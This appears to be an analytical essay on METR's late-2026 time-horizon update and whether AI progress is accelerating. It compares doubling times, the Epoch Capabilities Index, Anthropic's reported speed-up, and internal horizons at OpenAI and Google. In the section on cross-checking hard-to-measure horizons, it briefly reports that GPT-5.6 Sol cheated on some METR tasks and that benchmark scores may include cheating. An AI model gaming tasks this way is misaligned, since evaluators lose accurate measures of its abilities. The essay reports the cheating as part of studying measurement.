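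In their October paper, Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics and another on how they model an index they call MCI.

It is important to check whether difficulty for AI still rises steadily with human time on the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If there were another between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement in a model could triple its horizon.

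Estimated human times make this check harder, because random errors in them make the relationship look flatter than it is. A task that truly takes 20 hours may be plotted at 80 hours, though it is still as easy for AI as other 20-hour tasks. In Barry's data, about 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6 doublings. If the new tasks' estimates are equally rough, and their true times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 16 and 256 hours, a straight line through those tasks alone would be about 35% as steep as the true relationship. The short tasks help determine the slope when METR fits a curve to the whole suite, but errors in the estimates alone could still produce a flat stretch among the longest tasks.

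### What the 3.6 months can be compared with

A doubling time of 3.6 months means horizons grow tenfold a year. On TH1.1, they have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023 and 17-fold a year since 2024.

The original plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019. Newsroom America reports that it showed a doubling every four months, which would make 3.6 months a slight acceleration. However, four months is close to later estimates that leave out the early models. Part of the apparent speed-up from seven months to 3.6 therefore comes from the choice of period.

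Faisal gives the 3.6-month figure without a starting year or an interval, but METR's earlier estimates narrow the possibilities. The table shows the doubling time needed to get from each earlier model's horizon to 40 hours. The ranges assume that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between July 1 and November 20, 2026.

| Starting model | Released | Horizon | Doublings to 40 hours | Doubling time (days) |
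|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 16.1 | 167–176 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 9.2 | 131–146 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 8.9 | 87–103 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 5.3 | 92–119 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1.7 | 84–166 |

The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) cannot describe the whole series since 2019, which would need at least 167 days. It fits a trend starting in 2025 well, because it is within the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trend starting in 2026 is also possible, but would be based on fewer than two doublings.

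A start in 2023 also fits after adjusting for the difference between a line through two points and a line fitted to all models. On TH1.1, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was 151 days, but METR's fitted trend since 2023 gave 131 days, which is 13% shorter. Reducing the GPT-4 range in the table by 13% gives about 114 to 127 days, and the shorter end is close to 110.

A start in 2024 fits less well. The range of doubling times from GPT-4o has an upper end of 103 days, and on TH1.1 the fitted doubling time since 2024 was slightly shorter than the one from the line between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. A fitted doubling time of 110 days would therefore be surprising unless the new suite had changed the horizon estimates for older models. The comparison combines estimates from two suites, so it can only suggest which period METR used.

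If the figure does cover models since 2023, the growth rate is 19% higher than in TH1.1 (131/110). METR's interval for the TH1.1 trend was 107 to 161 days, which just includes 110 days. More importantly, growth has been faster since early 2025, so adding another year of models would have shortened the doubling time even if nothing else had changed.

The doubling time could have dropped 16%, from 131 days to 110, without the recent pace increasing or the new tasks stretching the scale, because a later fit includes more models from the period of faster growth. Suppose that models came out at an even pace from March 2023, and that horizons doubled every 183 days until February 2025 (the rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and every 97 days after that (the rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6). A line fitted to all models up to November 2025 would have a doubling time of 157 days. Extending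 the fit to November 2026 would shorten that by 17%, to 130 days.

If the figure covers models since 2024, growth was 19% slower than on TH1.1. One more year of models would lengthen the doubling time from 89 to 110 days only if horizons had doubled about every 200 days during that year. But horizons doubled every 75 to 124 days between Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) and GPT-6 Astra (40 hours), so a real slowdown of that size seems unlikely. If METR did find 110 days for models since 2024, revised horizons for the older models would be a more likely explanation.

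METR can remove most of this ambiguity by reporting doubling times on the combined suite for the same periods and models as before, leaving out models released after November 2025. Comparing these with the earlier doubling times would show how much the new tasks alone changed the trend. Adding the newer models would then show how much recent progress changed it.

A week-long horizon lies between Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026, about 24 hours and more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon doesn't show which forecast was closer, because a stronger model was available by the time of the update.

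### Tests of judgement

METR designed the update to learn about AI systems' ability to speed up AI research, which it had also examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Research involves choices that a program cannot easily check, such as which question to pursue, so METR added tests of judgement.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the designs useful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These results are hard to reconcile if being above the bar means that METR could use the design. The staff may have judged overall quality separately from usefulness, or "borderline" may mean that the best designs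 still needed too much work.

In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR probably drew these arguments from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a set of rated conceptual arguments that it had used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5.

Earlier in the year, METR had seen weak judgement from AI in its short evaluations. In June, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. METR also found that, in an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. By September, METR was testing Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which the model conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

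Meanwhile, AI models kept improving on tasks with a clear score. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on Mythos 5.2's performance in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, the competition to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. The score is the training time, so METR can compare AI models without anyone having to judge their work.

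The judgement tests do not fit on the time-horizon curve, because the curve assumes that tasks are harder for AI the longer they take people. Grading an argument might take a person half an hour. For a model with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts 98% success on half-hour tasks. When models do worse than people at such grading, the reason has little to do with how long the task takes.

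Adding these results to the fit could even lengthen the horizon, as failures on very easy tasks did for Opus 4.6. A strong coder with poor judgement might then appear to have a longer horizon than an equally strong coder with good judgement.

Scoring is also difficult because calculating a time horizon requires pass-or-fail results, and METR would have to choose a pass mark to convert its staff's ratings into them. If the pass mark is a design that METR would use, every model has failed and the results can't show progress. If it is "borderline above the bar", Opus 5.5 passes and the models of a year ago fail, which looks like a sudden jump. The ratings themselves can't give a doubling time either, because they have an order but there is no reason to think the steps between them are equal.

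The suite also has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal). He expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

### Reactions and the gap to everyday work

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticized how people interpret AI benchmarks, called METR's move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would take much more work, according to Newsroom America.

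Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. METR notes that its 2025 paper had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score.

The size of the difference led to a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published the day after the update. The article compared METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The METR-style estimates for the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

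Naam derived those estimates by converting the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, not from TH2. They are still plausible for models with a 50% horizon near a working week, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours with a slope of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours. His comparison is good evidence that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks does not correspond to a week of ordinary work at these companies. METR gives the same warning about its tasks, although a factor of more than 30 is larger than many readers would expect.

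A constant gap would affect only the level of the trend. If horizons on real work were 33 times shorter but also doubled every 110 days, they would reach any given length about a year and a half later. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Faisal estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

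METR's new trend cannot explain a threefold increase in the gap. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons lengthen only 2.6-fold even over five months, so the gap could triple only if OpenAI's internal horizon had shrunk, and Naam reports that it grew. The comparison must involve a steeper curve, such as the forecast in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that Naam also criticises. Slower growth on real work is still possible, but a few months of one company's data are not enough to establish a different doubling time.

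Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Like METR's tests of judgement, this test sets a threshold that every model has so far missed. That makes it useful for checking what a long horizon means in practice, but not yet for measuring how fast the gap is closing.

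## Checking the speed-up against other measures

Benchmarks that use neither METR's tasks nor its human completion times also show AI progress speeding up from 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Across the same three models, the growth rate of ECI scores rose about 1.7-fold and that of METR's horizons rose 1.9-fold, so changes in how METR measures horizons cannot fully explain the speed-up. The index is much less useful for estimating the doubling time itself, because converting its scores into horizons requires METR's own scale. Internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggest far shorter horizons on everyday work, but they cover too few months to establish a growth rate.

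### How the index links benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They model each score as

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and it doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

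Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model Y scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on a hard one, and model Z scores 88% on the hard one. A score of 88% has log-odds of about 2. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, Y is two units above X and Z is two units above Y, so Z is four units above X, although X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

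The gap between Y and Z depends on the hard benchmark's α. Z would be two units above Y if α were 1, one unit above if it were 2, and four units above if it were 0.5. If the three models had come out a year apart, progress would look steady in the first case, slower in the second and twice as fast in the third. Determining α takes at least two models scored on both benchmarks, because the gap between them on the easy benchmark sets the unit for the hard one. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores.

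They suspect that the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, since few models do well on them yet. Overestimating the benchmarks' difficulty could also inflate the scores of the few models that do well, which would exaggerate recent progress. They also had limited control over the scaffolds. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but the outside results generally used different scaffolds for different models.

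The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues say that this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. They found that Anthropic's Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and to fall short on GeoBench, which involves working with images. The same difference appears in METR's results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost identical scores on the public index, 150.00 and 149.97, but their horizons on METR's TH1.1 suite are 214 and 320 minutes.

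A difference between developers would affect a trend line that begins with an OpenAI model and ends with an Anthropic one. If Anthropic's models generally have horizons 1.5 times as long as those of OpenAI models with the same index scores, correcting for this would raise the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 141 days to about 153.

### When the index sped up

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' capabilities and estimated from the data that the bend came in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 units a year after it, a 1.95-fold increase in slope. They had decided to count only a doubling of the slope as a detected acceleration, so the increase fell just short of their threshold.

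The researchers tested their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up. It still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. When they built a twofold acceleration into the data, the method usually detected it within two or three months. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to look for other evidence.

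Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI later reported that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024. It also reported a 40% speed-up in the growth of METR's horizons in October 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis splits the models by type instead of date. Since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

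In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight shapes of growth to the earlier data from each of four measures, then checked how well each shape predicted the later data. The measures were the index, METR's horizons on TH1.1, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

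The mathematics score is useful here because it does not depend on METR's tasks, human times or agent software. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for these conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML results precede the first reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go undetected.

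A more direct comparison uses the same models on both scales. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the public index rose 15.6 points in 713 days, or 8.0 points a year. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it rose 13.2 points in 346 days, or 13.9 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Over the same two periods, METR's doubling time fell from 183 days to 97, a 1.9-fold speed-up. If Barry's correction for noise in the human times is right, the later doubling time is 118 days and the speed-up is 1.6-fold.

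The index therefore roughly matches METR's estimate of the size of the change. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 121 to 130 points, and across that interval the speed-up on the index ranges from 1.3-fold to 2.3-fold.

The two may agree because they share a bias. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that people design benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies may train models in response to benchmarks. Nearly all these tests are also scored automatically, as METR's tasks are, so if companies began concentrating on automatically scored problems in 2024, all the measures would show a speed-up at the same time.

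### Turning index scores into horizons

Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon fairly well. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measurements and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. The resulting formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

It predicts a horizon of just under four minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and about three hours for GPT-5, at 2.65. Most single benchmarks predicted horizons less well. The 18 with enough data had a median R² of 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than using the average horizon as the guess for every model.

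Leading models gained 0.55 units a year over the whole period, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Under the formula, that means horizons grow 7.6-fold a year and double about every 125 days (4.1 months). The slopes before and after the April 2024 bend give doubling times of about 195 and 100 days, respectively.

These figures do not independently confirm METR's doubling times, because the formula was fitted to METR's horizons and carries over any stretch in METR's scale. All seven models with published estimates on both TH1 and TH1.1 have index scores. A line fitted to their TH1 horizons gives one doubling for every 5.0 index points, while a line fitted to their TH1.1 horizons gives one for every 3.9. At the same 14 points a year, the doubling time is therefore 130 days on TH1 and 101 days on TH1.1. The index can show that the pace changed, but not which suite has the right scale.

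The index can also help a little in judging whether TH1.1 ranks and spaces the models more sensibly than TH1. For those seven models, the index explains 99% of the variation in log horizon on TH1.1 and 96% on TH1. Most of the improvement comes from the two versions of GPT-4, whose index scores are within a quarter of a point of each other. Their horizons are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes on TH1.1, but on TH1 the later version's horizon was more than 50% longer than the earlier one's. Lower estimates for these two models produced about three quarters of the apparent speed-up in the seven-model line, so the closer fit is some evidence that TH1.1 corrected a fault in the old suite. However, seven models is a small sample, and the index scores of the GPT-4 versions are uncertain by several points.

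The TH1.1 line also provides a rough check on horizons that METR found hard to measure. It predicts 10.6 hours for Opus 4.6, which was not used to fit the line. METR's corrected estimate was 12 hours, and Barry's preferred curve gave 8.4. The line predicts 31 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is between the 11.3 hours METR found when it counted cheating as failure and the 71 hours it found when it discarded the cheating runs. The 31-hour prediction is well beyond any horizon used to fit the line, and benchmark scores may also include some cheating. Kinniment and colleagues now model METR's own index, MCI, alongside their horizons.

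### Anthropic: a faster pace or one large jump?

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, reported the largest recent speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. They used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models.

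METR estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covers only capabilities on well-specified tasks.

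With models from all developers in the data, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR says the difference may arise because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9-fold speed-up is measurement error.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

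Some readers saw a one-time jump in the results that METR interpreted as a faster pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the objection that, if one looks only at public models, Claude Mythos could be a single step up, with progress before and after it at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) Such a step can easily look like a change of slope. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, with one additional jump of 6 points in the middle of a year. A straight line fitted to that year's scores rises 24 points, which looks like 1.6 times the old pace.

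The two readings lead to different forecasts. A one-off jump multiplies all later horizons by a constant factor, while a steeper slope shortens the doubling time for as long as it lasts.

METR's answer relies on the unreleased models, which add data points after Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that these points rule out a one-time jump with no change of pace. Adding the latest of these models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, reported in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

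The refits by dprkay suggest that Anthropic's models may have both jumped in capability at Mythos and improved faster afterwards. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the published points well, and delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos raises the factor only to 1.69. The unreleased models also provide less new information than their number suggests. Two of them share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. Anthropic's rate of improvement may therefore have risen by a factor closer to 1.6 than 1.9, with the jump accounting for the rest of the apparent speed-up.

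METR's horizon series can barely test this, because only one step, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, falls wholly after October 2025 and has estimates at both ends. The doubling time for that step is about two months on the published figures, but nearly five months if Barry's noise correction is right for Opus 4.6.

### One speed-up per company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that each company's progress sped up only once, although the 2024 bend and the Anthropic result could suggest that the pace of progress doubled twice. On this account, OpenAI's models improved about twice as fast from 2024 and set most of the records for a while, so the industry trend was OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

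Scores on Epoch AI's public index broadly support this.

| Company | Models compared | Period | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 – May 2024 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 – August 2025 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | August 2025 – April 2026 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 – June 2024 | 11.1 |
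| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 – September 2025 | 13.3 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 – June 2026 | 22.4 |

OpenAI's pace changed little after 2024, while Anthropic's rose by about 70% in the last period. The 70% figure depends heavily on where the period ends. If it ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days before Fable 5, Anthropic's pace is 16.4 points a year, 23% above the previous period. If it ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, the pace is 18.0 points a year, an increase of 35%.

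Because the leading company changed, METR's trend line through record-setting models can steepen even if no company keeps accelerating. The change also makes another doubling of the pace less likely than two doublings in a row would suggest. Todd also notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the index's existing post-2024 trend, though Anthropic's version of the index makes this less clear.

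The cause of the speed-up is still in dispute. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. dprkay quotes a passage from METR's report in which an Anthropic researcher favors a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

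### A measure with no tasks at all

OpenAI has published figures for log-perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on tasks, human times, scaffolds or pass marks. Log-perplexity measures how badly, on average, a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code before any further training.

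The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on an unchanged text fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. An unchanged text is close to ideal for comparing old and new models, so this is good evidence that something in the models really changed.

This does not mean that horizons are now growing seven times as fast. From 2022 to 2025, METR's horizons rose from well under an hour to several hours while log-perplexity barely moved. Much of that progress must have come from training after the prediction stage, which log-perplexity leaves out, or from small gains in prediction that had large effects on tasks. The speed-up also came at a different time in each series: April 2024 in the index, around October 2025 for Anthropic's models, and four months after that in OpenAI's prediction scores.

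The UK AI Security Institute's time horizons on hacking tasks are less useful as a cross-check because their trend depends heavily on the token budget.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that Naam found at 80% success are based on internal figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, and the safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

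Naam also gives a larger ratio for OpenAI, 133, but the increase comes from different inputs and is not evidence that the gap is widening. Most of it comes from the choice of model. The ratio of 33 compares the same model on both sides, whereas the ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's horizon with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on September 1, three times the estimate for the matched model. The rest comes from using an internal horizon of 12 minutes instead of the adjusted 16.

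The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation from the index. It is probably too long, because GPT-6 Astra's week-long 50% horizon on METR's new suite implies an 80% horizon of only about eight hours.

A large gap still remains, and several features of the internal tasks would produce one. One is that the tasks differ greatly in kind. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. If both kinds of task were equally long and the log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with each doubling of length, the horizon would be 16 times as long for the checks as for the coding tasks. An average over the company's work therefore depends on how much of each kind it includes.

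The 80% threshold makes the gap larger. Real work includes tasks that no agent could finish, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment was wrong or the agent lacked access to a file. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the same slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon becomes five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. If 20% or more of tasks are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

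OpenAI's results look closer to METR's at around 50% success than at 80%. Udinmwen reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. If those hours are human time and the 46% figure covers the same work as the 16-minute horizon, together they imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's suite is about 18 times as long, compared with Naam's ratio of 33 at 80% success.

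Human help makes OpenAI's successes harder to compare with METR's. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. METR's agents get no such help. The four to eight hours are also how long the agents worked, not how long the tasks would take a person.

That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is consistent with the internal horizon, because an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task can still have an 80% horizon of minutes across all the tasks its users give it.

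Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it says some parts of the work are becoming automated. Google's finding is about how much AI speeds up its research, while METR's factor of two for Anthropic is about how fast models improve, whatever the cause, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But Google's finding makes it harder to assume that every leading company has sped up as Anthropic has.

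OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly between June and October. Naam takes this as a sign of a widening gap, but a change in the tasks could also explain it, because employees choose what to give the agents. OpenAI's September report describes agents handling increasingly complex work and succeeding at it more often. If tasks of a given length became hard enough to cut an unchanged agent's success rate from 80% to 67%, that alone would cancel the 2.2-fold growth expected over four months at a doubling time of 110 days.

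An internal series like this has no anchor tasks, so readers cannot use it to separate the effect of better agents from the effect of harder assignments. OpenAI could fix this by keeping a sample of its June tasks, with the code as it stood then, and running each later model on them.
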